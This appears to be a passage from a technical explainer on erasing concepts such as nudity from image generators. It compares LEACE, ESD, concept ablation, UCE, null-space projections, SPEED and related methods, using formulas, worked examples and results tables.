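Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, from which they erased the person's gender. A linear classifier could then do no better than guess the gender, but accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of a language model did much more harm to the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. A small edit can therefore do a lot of damage if the model depends on what it removes. An image generator may similarly depend on its knowledge of bare bodies to draw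 clothed ones, though this experiment can't show that.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose sexual pictures sit at −1 and +1 on a line, in equal numbers, and all other pictures sit at 0. Both groups average 0, so no linear classifier can separate them, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. A generator's network is nonlinear and could in principle use such a pattern. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can make a concept undetectable to every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embedding.

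In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". They erased one attribute at a time from the embeddings of four image encoders, then trained new classifiers to detect it. Their score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random picture with the attribute above a random picture without it, so 0.5 is chance. On new pictures, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, but small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903, which shows that most of the information was still there.

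### When the concepts are correlated

He and colleagues also proved a limit that applies even to linear classifiers. Their work concerns medical embeddings that hospitals share, but the result is easy to restate for pictures of women.

Suppose women appear in 80% of sexual pictures and 40% of other pictures (invented numbers), and a linear score averages 1 for women and 0 for men. The score then averages 0.8 for sexual pictures and 0.4 for the others, so it partly predicts whether a picture is sexual. LEACE has to make the two averages equal, either by making the score useless for telling women from men or by shifting the sexual pictures down by 0.4 relative to the rest. In the second case, women average 0.6 in sexual pictures and 1.0 in the others, so the score can still be used to tell which pictures of women are sexual.

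When two attributes are correlated, an eraser cannot hide one of them both in the whole population and within each group without giving up the linear signal for the other. TC-LEACE, the alternative from He and colleagues, removes the differences within each group and leaves the overall correlation alone. They tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays, aiming to hide whether the patient had a chest tube but keep whether the patient had a collapsed lung. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

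| Score (0.5 is chance) | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's accuracy much more than TC-LEACE did, but hid the tube no better within each diagnosis. TC-LEACE's advantage depends on a strong correlation. Most attribute pairs in CelebA were only weakly correlated, and the improvement over all pairs there was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

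For image generators, this suggests estimating the sexual concept to remove by comparing sexual with non-sexual pictures of women, and doing the same separately for men. Comparing sexual pictures with all other pictures would partly measure the difference between women and men, and erasing that difference would damage the concept "woman".

Another approach is to protect a chosen concept explicitly. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) requires LEACE's edit to preserve the covariance between the embeddings and a label one wants to keep. This is impossible if the target and the protected label lie along the same direction. In He and colleagues' X-ray test, the extra condition made almost no difference to linear classifiers retrained after the edit. It could matter more in a generator whose later layers are not retrained, because those layers still use the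 original directions.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) drops the restriction to linear classifiers and asks how much information can survive if an edit removes every trace of a concept. Write $X$ for the original representation, $Y$ for the edited one and $C$ for the concept. If $Y$ contains no information about $C$, then

$$I(Y;X)\le H(X\mid C).$$

The left side is the information the edited representation keeps about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once we know whether the concept is present. For example, if there are eight equally likely pictures and four are sexual, identifying a picture takes 3 bits. Knowing whether it is sexual leaves four candidates, or 2 bits, so perfect erasure can keep at most 2 of the 3 bits.

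The bound counts bits without regard to their meaning, so a small loss doesn't guarantee that the result is usable. An eraser could reach the bound by giving each sexual picture the same code as one harmless picture, so that a nude might share its code with a mountain landscape. This eraser would keep 2 bits, but a generator could do nothing sensible with the shared code. The derivation also assumes that every representation is either clearly sexual or clearly not, which excludes the borderline pictures that make pornography hard to define.

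### How separable are concepts?

Xie and colleagues defend the assumption that concepts are at least partly separate inside a model. They state that token embeddings often occupy distinct regions, and that the U-Net represents visual attributes in dedicated patterns of channels. They also say that one method, Few-shot Unlearning, struggles with abstract or highly entangled concepts such as "freedom" and "church".

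The experiments with LEACE support a weak version of the assumption. Erasing gender lowered accuracy in predicting professions by two percentage points, and on CelebA the linear classifiers' scores for the attributes that were meant to be kept fell by less than 0.02 on average. But the neural networks could still detect the erased attributes, so the information was not confined to the direction that LEACE removed. None of these tests were done on the internal representations of an image generator, and a generator does not necessarily use the information that a classifier can find.

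## How is a model retrained to steer away from a prompt?

Finding a concept's direction inside a generator is hard, but a developer can remove the concept without knowing its direction. Most of the methods below counteract the change that a word such as "nudity" makes to the noise prediction, so they may also remove other things the word brings into the image.

### Steering during generation

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, used the difference without any training. Their system predicts the noise three times at each step: without a prompt, with the user's prompt, and with a fixed text that describes unwanted content. It then computes

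$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}}=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+\alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}-\gamma),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,(\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

Without $\gamma$, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the latent, to limit the correction to the parts of the picture that are becoming unsafe. It is zero wherever the prediction for the user's prompt exceeds the prediction for the unsafe text by at least a set threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a cap of 1. Most settings also delay the correction for several steps so the composition can form first.

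On the sexual prompts in I2P, two classifiers together flagged 35% of the unedited model's images. The four settings of Safe Latent Diffusion, from weak to maximum, lowered this to 23%, 14%, 9% and 6%. Schramowski and colleagues suspect that most of the images still flagged at the maximum setting were false alarms. FID rose from 14.4 to 18.8, so the images became somewhat less like real ones.

The settings also differ in what they leave in the picture. The weak setting may suppress nudity in clearly pornographic images but leave it in oil paintings. The medium setting tended to add something like a bikini, and the two strongest added more and more cloth, up to a dress. A developer who wants to keep painted nudes might therefore choose the weak setting, but it spares paintings only because it steers less strongly, and it still let through two thirds of the flagged images.

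The fixed text that defines the target lists 20 terms, including "sexual", "nudity", "bodily fluids", "blood" and "weapons". The model makes a single prediction for the whole list, so a childbirth scene could be corrected for both nudity and blood. The prediction also contains associations from the training data. When Schramowski and colleagues prompted the unedited model with the names of 50 countries followed by "body", over 75% of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, against an average of 35%. The strong setting cut Japan's figure to 12% and the average to 9%, but the countries with the most nudity before the correction still tended to have the most afterwards.

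### Training the steering into the weights

Users who have the weights can switch such steering off, so ESD, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, trains a similar correction into the weights themselves. Its derivation starts from the distribution of images they would like the edited model to have:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the original model's probability of producing image $x$, and $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows the target concept $c$. The more clearly an image shows the concept, the less likely it becomes, and $\eta$ sets how strong this effect is. Bayes' rule gives $P(c\mid x)=P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. After taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to the image, the constant $P(c)$ disappears:

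$$\nabla\log P_{\text{new}}(x)=\nabla\log P(x)-\eta\,\big(\nabla\log P(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P(x)\big).$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction estimates this kind of gradient, apart from a negative factor that depends only on the step. Replacing each gradient with the corresponding prediction gives ESD's training target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\text{without}}-\eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

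This is the guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$. Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "nudity". With $\eta=1$, the target is −0.1. Guidance then amplifies the reversal. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, while the edited model's is 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, if training hasn't changed the prediction without a prompt.

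Training takes 1,000 steps. In each step, the model being edited partly denoises an image for the prompt "nudity". A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image with and without the prompt, and training adjusts the edited model so its prediction for "nudity" moves closer to the target.

ESD needs no pictures, because the frozen copy already contains whatever the model has learned about the word, so a developer doesn't have to collect and label pornography. But this also means that nobody checks what the difference contains. If the training data link "nudity" with women or with bare arms, the reversal pushes the model away from those too. The loss has no term for content that should stay, and *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring both related and unrelated concepts. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for tending to replace the target with something completely unrelated,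 which is unsurprising because the formula only describes what to move away from.

Erasing a concept under one wording also removes it only partly under others. Gandikota and colleagues erased five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "Famous Tower in Paris", one at a time, then prompted each edited model with "Eiffel Tower". The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. They took this as evidence that ESD responds to meaning, though about half of the towers remained.

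### The choice of layers

ESD can train either the cross-attention layers or all the other layers of the U-Net. Training cross-attention mainly changes images whose prompts name the target. After Gandikota and colleagues erased "Van Gogh" this way, other painters' styles changed little. When they trained the other layers, parts of Van Gogh's style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles.

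For nudity they wanted this wider reach, because many I2P prompts produce nudity without mentioning it. At $\eta=3$, 23% of the images from sexual prompts were still flagged after training cross-attention, compared with 12% after training the other layers. In the main result, training the other layers at $\eta=1$ reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, or by 83%. These figures are from 2023, and the prompts were not designed to defeat an erasure method.

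The wider reach harms unrelated content. With $\eta=1$, a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ten kinds of ordinary object fell by 7%. Raising $\eta$ to 10 increased the removal of nudity only from 83% to 92%, but increased the loss of accuracy to 34%. Retraining the same layers also worked badly when Gandikota and colleagues erased the objects themselves. Erasing "French horn" cut recognition of the other nine classes from 76% to 49%. Erasing "church" mostly removed features such as crosses, and the classifier still recognised 54% of the churches.

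*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes that removing nudity requires training layers outside cross-attention. It suggests that the problem is instead the reversed target, because other systems that steer with negative guidance also had trouble removing nudity beyond a certain point. This explanation is a conjecture, but it's a plausible reason to try a different target.

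### Redirecting to an anchor

Setting $\eta$ to zero makes the target simply the prediction without a prompt. A method called SDD does roughly this, according to *All but One*. Concept ablation, which Kumari and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the prediction for an anchor concept instead. The loss is

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\text{anchor}}\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{anchor}}$ is the prediction for a prompt such as "a clothed person". In the version tested by *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), training adjusts the cross-attention layers for 100 steps per concept.

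If the anchor's prediction in the earlier example is 0.4, concept ablation moves the prediction for "nudity" from 0.5 to 0.4, whereas ESD moves it to −0.1. The change is smaller because both prompts describe a person, and whatever they share stays in place. The developer has some control over what is removed, because it depends on the difference between the two prompts. For example, pairing "a naked woman on a beach" with "a clothed woman on a beach" should target nudity without also targeting women or beaches.

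Pictures for the two prompts can still differ in more than clothing. If "a clothed person" usually gives a person standing in a street, the edited model may learn to draw that whenever it is asked for a nude, even a life model in a studio. The change can also spread to other concepts through the shared weights. *All but One* reports that redirecting to a broader anchor affects nearby concepts.

SPM, which Lyu and colleagues published in 2024, tries to limit this spread by making the edit depend on the prompt. It adds a small adapter to a layer with weights $W$, so that the output for an input $x$ becomes

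$$y=Wx+g\,(v\cdot x)\,u.$$

Training sets the vectors $v$ and $u$. The product $v\cdot x$ controls how much of $u$ the adapter adds to the output, and the adapter counts as one-dimensional because this product is a single number. The factor $g$ depends on how similar the prompt is to the target's name. It is close to 1 for "a naked man" and close to 0 for "a red truck", so the adapter leaves the truck almost unchanged.

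This protects content whose wording is far from the target's, but ambiguous words remain a problem. A prompt for nude-coloured lipstick may get a large $g$, and a prompt for a painting of bathers may get a small $g$ but still produce nudes.

### Training against other wordings

AdvUnlearn and Receler address these gaps in wording with adversarial training. They alternate between finding an input that still produces the target and training the model to give a harmless result for it. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) explains that both build on ESD's objective. Both also add a penalty for changing the results on a keep set, which is content that should stay the same.

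The target is now a growing collection of inputs that bring the concept back, rather than just a word. Some of these inputs are presumably close to harmless prompts, so the training can also affect neighbouring concepts. When Receler erased "cat", the model also lost most tigers, which fits this explanation. Receler also penalises changes outside the part of the picture where the target appears, which protects the sofa under a cat. This penalty probably helps less with nudity, because the target region is the person's body.

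AdvUnlearn's developers tried training different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and got the most robust removal from the text encoder. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, compared it with the other methods on three sets of prompts written to bring nudity back:

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Images with nudity, % | FID | CLIP score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.6 | – | 31.5 | – |
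| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 82.3 | 13.5 | 30.0 | none |
| SPM | 82.8 | 5.5 | 31.4 | 1.2 hours |
| ESD | 32.6 | 12.0 | 30.6 | 0.7 hours |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4 | 14.4 | 29.2 | 15 hours |

The last three columns cover harmless captions and the resources needed for training. SPM preserves the most and removes the least nudity, as expected if its adapter hardly acts on unusual wordings. AdvUnlearn removes nearly all the nudity, but its images match harmless prompts less well than any other method's in the table. Farashah and colleagues developed a competing method, so these results are not neutral.

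They also tested removing celebrities. After AdvUnlearn had erased one celebrity, a detector found a face in only 71% of the images generated for that person's name. For ESD the share was between 66% and 74%, depending on how many celebrities they erased at once. Some of the apparent success in removing an identity therefore came from images with no visible face.

### Do these methods work on newer generators?

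Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, another openly released generator, replace the U-Net with a transformer. Text and image tokens pass through joint attention layers, so there are no separate cross-attention layers to train. These models predict a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move, instead of noise.

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because of how that model schedules its steps. This seems too strong, because *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports results for ESD on FLUX, presumably with the loss rewritten for velocities. The same paper also tests concept ablation and EraseAnything, a 2025 method designed for this kind of model. EraseAnything trains attention layers inside the transformer and treats removing the target and preserving other content as two linked optimisation problems.

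The test involved erasing ten groups of three objects, such as a church, a golf ball and a spaniel. On average, EraseAnything left 21% of the erased objects recognisable and preserved 55% of the others. ESD left 23% and preserved 69%, while concept ablation left only 2% and preserved 61%. EraseAnything, though made for FLUX, thus did no better overall than the two older methods. The test comes from a rival method's developers and is weak evidence about nudity, which is harder to define than these objects.

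**TEA**, Farashah and colleagues' method, avoids having to deal with differences between architectures by training only the text encoders. A language model wrote 50 explicit prompts and five harmless counterparts for each, such as "woman in floral summer dress in garden" for a prompt describing a topless woman in a garden. A small classifier learns to distinguish explicit prompts from harmless ones by their token embeddings. The encoder then learns to give explicit prompts embeddings that resemble those of harmless ones, while a second loss keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts close to their original values.

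The idea resembles LEACE's, but TEA works with a nonlinear classifier and comes with a bound on the generated images:

$$R_{\text{explicit}}\le R_{\text{harmless}}+D.$$

The two $R$ terms are the rates at which each kind of prompt produces nudity. $D$ is the largest difference between the share of explicit prompts and the share of harmless prompts that any one classifier in a suitable family marks. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time and the best classifier marks 60% of explicit prompts but 50% of harmless ones, explicit prompts can produce nudity at most 11% of the time. Nobody can measure $D$ exactly, since a stronger classifier than the trained discriminator might produce a larger difference. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the two sets.

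On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA lowered the nudity rate from 92.6% to 1.1% on the same three sets of prompts, after about five seconds of training. Its CLIP score of 30.7 was better than AdvUnlearn's. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the nudity rate fell from 42.8% to 7.5%, and the CLIP score fell from 32.3 to 31.1. Farashah and colleagues also copied two of the retrained encoders into FLUX without further training, which lowered the nudity rate from 66.2% to 24.5%.

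The FLUX figures depend heavily on the detector. NudeNet marked many clothed people as nude, apparently because of visible shoulders and midriffs. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether images are safe, gave much lower rates for the same pictures. On the hardest set of prompts, NudeNet's rate fell from 72% to 48% after erasure, and LlavaGuard's fell from 47% to 16%. On the other two sets, LlavaGuard's rate was below 1% after erasure.

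TEA's pairs of prompts define its target, and they cover more than pornography. The explicit prompts include a nude pregnant woman posing and black-and-white nude photography, and their counterparts describe people in gowns, coats and turtlenecks. The encoder therefore learns to add clothes to non-sexual nudes too. That suits a developer who wants to remove all photographic nudity, but not one who wants to keep the ability to generate images of life models.

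The training also affects words that the two kinds of prompt share, such as "woman". When Farashah and colleagues limited the training to the words that carried the explicit meaning, harmless images degraded slightly less. But the average nudity rate rose from 1.1% to 11.8%, because later words in the prompt also carry information about nudity.

**Few-step models** are trained to imitate a slower generator in two to eight steps instead of 50 or more. In an ordinary diffusion model, an error in the predicted noise translates directly into an error in the predicted picture. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can fail in few-step models, which may compute the picture differently. Training on noise errors may then have little effect on the pictures the model produces.

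CePU trains the model on pairs of pictures. It adds noise to an unwanted picture and denoises it with a harmless prompt, which gives a safe version with much the same layout. For each picture, it compares the model's predictions of the finished image from two neighbouring noise levels. Training makes the two predictions agree more than the original model's do for the safe picture, and less than the original model's do for the unwanted one. The model learns what to avoid from the visible differences between the pictures, so if the face or background also differs, it could learn to avoid those details too.

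Patel and colleagues tested nudity removal on DreamShaper and SD-Turbo, two few-step models derived from Stable Diffusion, by counting exposed body parts across six sets of prompts. They also erased Angelina Jolie's likeness from DreamShaper and checked whether a detector still recognised other celebrities:

| Method | Body parts, DreamShaper | Body parts, SD-Turbo | Other celebrities recognised, % |
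|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3,120 | 876 | 68 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 941 | 683 | 20 |
| ESD, other layers | 648 | 33 | 2 |
| Concept ablation | 152 | 633 | 13 |
| CePU | 130 | 6 | 55 |

The older methods give erratic results. Concept ablation removes 95% of the detections from DreamShaper but only 28% from SD-Turbo. ESD with the other layers removes nearly all of them from SD-Turbo, but the model's CLIP score on harmless prompts drops from 0.313 to 0.259, meaning it follows those prompts less closely. All four methods make Jolie unrecognisable to the detector, but only CePU leaves most of the other celebrities intact.

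## Can other content be protected by listing it?

When ESD removed Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper, most other celebrities disappeared too, and nothing in ESD's training loss protected them. Concepts usually survive if they are listed in a keep set and the edit is computed to preserve them. But nobody can list everything, and such an edit can damage unlisted concepts more than an edit computed without a list.

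### Least squares with a keep set

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, built such a list into UCE, which changes only the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers. Write $W_0$ for one of these matrices before the edit and $W$ for the same matrix afterwards. For each target embedding $c$, the developer chooses the output $v^*$ that it should give from now on. To erase a painter, this could be the old output for "art", and for nudity it is the old output for an empty prompt. Each kept embedding $p$ should still give $W_0p$. UCE looks for the matrix that comes closest to meeting both demands:

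$$\min_W\ \sum_{c\in E}\|Wc-v^*\|^2+\sum_{p\in P}\|Wp-W_0p\|^2,$$

where $E$ is the set of targets and $P$ is the keep set. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c\in E}v^*c^{T}+\sum_{p\in P}W_0\,pp^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c\in E}cc^{T}+\sum_{p\in P}pp^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

This needs no pictures and no training.

A two-dimensional example shows what the keep set does. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, so that every embedding comes out as it went in. The target is (1, 0), which should become zero, and the keep set contains only (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives

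$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The target becomes (0, 0), and the listed concept stays exactly at (0.6, 0.8). But an unlisted concept at (0.6, −0.8), which overlaps with the target just as much, moves to (−0.6, −0.8), the exact opposite of the listed concept. Projecting out the target would have moved it half as far, to (0, −0.8), so protecting the listed concept doubled the damage to the unlisted one.

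This happens because the target consists only of the horizontal coordinate, so the edit has to delete that coordinate. To keep the listed concept's horizontal value at 0.6, the new matrix replaces the deleted coordinate with 0.75 times the vertical one. It does the same to every other embedding, whether or not the result matches the original value. If the listed concept were swimwear and the unlisted one breastfeeding, the edit would preserve swimwear but change breastfeeding into something else.

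In the real method, Gandikota and colleagues also add an artificial kept concept along each axis, because the second bracket has an inverse only if the embeddings in it cover all 768 dimensions. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which turns UCE's formula into a repeated update that leaves a sparse matrix, notes that adding such concepts also helps preservation. If these artificial concepts have full weight in the example, the unlisted concept moves only to (0.22, −0.8), but the target keeps 55% of its length and the listed concept moves to (0.44, 0.8). The artificial concepts therefore spread the damage more evenly but weaken the erasure.

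Gandikota and colleagues tested how long the list has to be by erasing ten artists while protecting keep sets of different sizes. They then used LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, to check how much the images changed for 100 artists on neither list. With at least 500 artists in the keep set, those images hardly changed.

Listing some content can also protect similar content that isn't listed, because a matrix that preserves a set of vectors also preserves every mixture of them. A list of five hundred painters probably covers most of the directions in which painters' vectors differ, so the vector for an unlisted painter is close to a mixture of those on the list. Listing painters would not protect breastfeeding in this way, because its vector is not a mixture of theirs.

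The protection also weakens as the number of targets grows. Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists and listed the rest for protection. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.3 to 30.1 after 100 erasures, and to 21.1 after 500.

Content far from the target may not need to be listed. When UCE erased ten kinds of object one at a time, with no list of content to keep, recognition of the erased object fell from 78% to 3% on average. Recognition of the other nine was 80%, slightly higher than before, compared with 63% when ESD was used.

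Nudity was harder to remove. UCE reduced the number of I2P images that a detector flagged by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD applied to the layers outside cross-attention, presumably because many of the prompts never mention nudity. But UCE changed everyday pictures about half as much as ESD did (an LPIPS of 0.12, against 0.23).

### Edits that cannot touch the list

UCE adds its erasure and preservation objectives together, so when they conflict, it compromises a little on each. Null-space methods instead require exact preservation. They allow only weight changes $\Delta W$ for which $\Delta W\,p=0$ for every listed $p$, so the edit can act only along directions perpendicular to every $p$.

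Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, compute such an edit in two steps. They first construct an anchor from a few safe concepts. If these are the columns of a matrix $S$, the anchor is

$$c^*=S(S^{T}S)^{+}S^{T}c,$$

the part of the target that the safe concepts can express (the plus sign marks a generalised inverse). With only one safe concept, they use that concept itself as the anchor. Next they collect the directions at right angles to the keep set as columns of a matrix $U$ and take $x=U^{T}c$, the part of the target that lies along them. The edit is

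$$\Delta W=\frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,x^{T}U^{T}}{\|x\|^2}.$$

A listed concept has no component along $U$, so the edit does not change it. For the target, the fraction makes its new output exactly equal to the anchor's old output.

In the two-dimensional example, the only direction at right angles to (0.6, 0.8) is (0.8, −0.6), and the target's part along it is 0.8. With zero as the anchor, the formula gives the same matrix as UCE without its extra term. The unlisted concept still ends up at (−0.6, −0.8), so the strict condition guarantees protection only for listed concepts.

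The division by $\|x\|^2$ also causes a problem when a listed concept is close to the target. Suppose the listed concept is much closer, at (0.96, 0.28). The target's part along the free direction is then only 0.28, and the top row of the new matrix becomes (0, 3.43). A concept at (0, 1), which had nothing in common with the target, now maps to (3.43, 1). Concepts close to the target, such as swimwear and life models when the target is nudity, most need protection, but protecting them can also do the most damage to other concepts.

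Zhang and colleagues compared their method, double projections, with UCE by erasing ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both methods used the same anchors, such as "temple" for "church" and "cat" for a breed of spaniel. UCE left 7.8% of the targets recognisable and lowered accuracy on the other nine classes by 6.7 percentage points. Double projections left 0.8% recognisable and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

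Most of the difference in erasure comes from two objects, the cassette player and the golf ball. UCE's published code edits only the last word of a name, so "ball" becomes "sphere" but "golf" still produces golf balls. Without these two objects, UCE leaves 1.3% and double projections leave 0.8%, so they erase almost equally well. UCE still does worse on preservation, losing 5.0 points while double projections lose 1.9. Gandikota and colleagues found no loss for UCE on the same classes under a different scoring rule, so the size of its loss depends on the set-up.

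Listed concepts can change even though the condition is exact, because the guarantee covers only one vector for each concept. In a real prompt, the word's position and the words around it change that vector a little. In FLUX, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by editing the embedding layer, where each word has a fixed vector. The average loss there was 0.6 points, against 2.2 for UCE. But an edit at that layer can't distinguish "naked" in "the naked eye" from "naked" in "a naked person".

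They also erased the cassette player from FLUX and tested seven other classes, from elephants to volleyballs. Accuracy on those classes fell by an average of 4.4 points with UCE and 0.4 with double projections. These results would be good evidence about unlisted content if all seven classes were unlisted. The paper presents the test as measuring generalisation beyond the keep set, but then describes the loudspeaker, one of the seven, as part of that set. These experiments covered only objects and painters' styles, not nudity.

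A single vector describes nudity poorly, so some methods remove a subspace, a set of several directions. One example is CURE, which Biswas and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026), CURE finds the main directions in the embeddings of a set of prompts and weights each one by its strength, up to a limit. It then projects the result out of the cross-attention weights, taking into account a second subspace of content to retain. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* instead classes CURE as a method that acts while the model is running. Whether CURE edits the weights matters to anyone who releases them. *HOSE* (2026) builds a separate protected subspace for each layer from embeddings of general knowledge.

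### When the list fills the space

Every listed concept uses up room. The number of free directions is

$$768-\text{rank}(P),$$

where the rank is the number of independent directions in the keep set. In the two-dimensional example, adding (0.6, −0.8) to the list uses up the plane. A strict null-space method then can't make any edit, and the target survives untouched. UCE without its extra term settles for a compromise that shrinks the target to 0.42 of its length and reduces the horizontal coordinate of both listed concepts from 0.6 to 0.25.

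Real lists easily reach this limit. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from keep sets of 1,352 fictional characters and 1,734 artistic styles. Earlier work on language models handled full lists by treating directions that the list hardly uses as if they were free, which makes the guarantee approximate. Li and colleagues found that with this approach, images of non-target concepts got worse as the list grew.

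SPEED's main remedy is to shorten the list. It computes a trial edit that only erases, measures how far this edit moves each listed concept, and drops those that move less than the average. It then adds slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts, using alterations that barely change the layer's output, so that the copies keep nearly the same meaning. It also holds fixed the vectors for the start marker and the empty prompt, which are used in generating every picture.

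Li and colleagues added these steps one by one while erasing Van Gogh. They measured damage as the FID between images from before and after the edit, averaged over Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio:

| Method | CLIP score for Van Gogh (unedited: 28.8) | Damage to four other painters |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 28.1 | 44.5 |
| Null-space condition with the full list | 27.2 | 50.4 |
| The same, with the two vectors held fixed | 27.2 | 48.2 |
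| The same, with the shortened list | 26.7 | 38.0 |
| SPEED (shortened list and altered copies) | 26.3 | 29.4 |

The null-space condition alone did not clearly improve on UCE. It removed more of Van Gogh but did more harm to the others. The large gains came from choosing the list better, which did not reduce erasure.

The difference between the methods grows with the number of targets. Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once, with another 100 as the keep set:

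| Method | Erased celebrities recognised, % | Listed celebrities recognised, % | CLIP score, everyday captions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.2 | 89.7 | 26.5 | – |
| UCE | 0.0 | 20.9 | 13.5 | 2 seconds |
| MACE | 4.8 | 80.2 | 24.8 | 29 minutes |
| SPEED | 5.9 | 85.5 | 26.2 | 5 seconds |

UCE lost most of the celebrities it was meant to protect, and its images barely matched ordinary captions any more. SPEED kept nearly all of the celebrities. But the third column includes only celebrities in the keep set, so it doesn't show what happened to unlisted ones.

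Li and colleagues explain UCE's failure with a proof that its error on the keep set is always above some positive value. This can't be true in general, because UCE leaves every listed concept unchanged, even with its extra term, if they are all at right angles to the target. Celebrities presumably overlap with one another, so the explanation may still be right in this case.

### Which neighbours belong on the list?

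Protecting a few related concepts seems to work better than trying to list everything. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* found that erasing a concept mainly affects a small group of related ones. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) found that, when erasing nudity, protecting the related concept "person" preserved the model's other abilities much better than protecting a neutral concept.

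The same paper automates the choice of which concepts to protect, so a developer doesn't have to guess in advance what the erasure will damage. Testing every possible concept would take too long, so the method starts from the target's own embedding and follows the gradient towards the concept that the erasure changes most. It then trains the model to erase the target while leaving that concept alone, and repeats the search as the model changes.

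But neighbours and synonyms can't be distinguished by damage alone. Erasing "nudity" should greatly change the output for "naked". If the search puts "naked" in the keep set, training protects what it should remove. SPEED's filter has the same weakness whenever the original list contains a synonym. To address this, CRCE uses a language model to sort related concepts, adding synonyms to the target and neighbours to the keep set. GrOCE uses a graph of concepts to determine what belongs to the target.

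Deciding whether a related term belongs to the concept being removed is mostly a question of vocabulary for cats and kittens, but for nudity the written specification had to settle it. Where a language model should put "life model" depends on that decision, which no graph or search can make. Content that merely appears alongside nudity in the training images is a different problem, because it may not seem related to nudity.

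A keep set also preserves the original model's faults. If a developer lists "Japanese" to protect pictures of Japanese people, the edit is meant to preserve the old output for that word, including any sexual association like the one Schramowski and colleagues found for Japan. To avoid this, the developer would have to give the word a new output, as UCE does when it corrects the balance of men and women in pictures of different professions.

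### Where to send the target

The choice of anchor also affects non-target concepts, because the edit is proportional to the difference between the anchor and the target. In the two-dimensional example, the unlisted concept moved by 1.2 when the target was sent to zero, but it moves by 0.76 when the target is sent to a nearby anchor at (0.8, 0.6). This is a reason to prefer close anchors, as *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* does. SELECT uses sibling concepts, which are other members of the same broader category. For a cassette player, a sibling might be a radio.

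An anchor can also be too close. Redirecting "naked" to "topless" would be a very small edit and would achieve very little.

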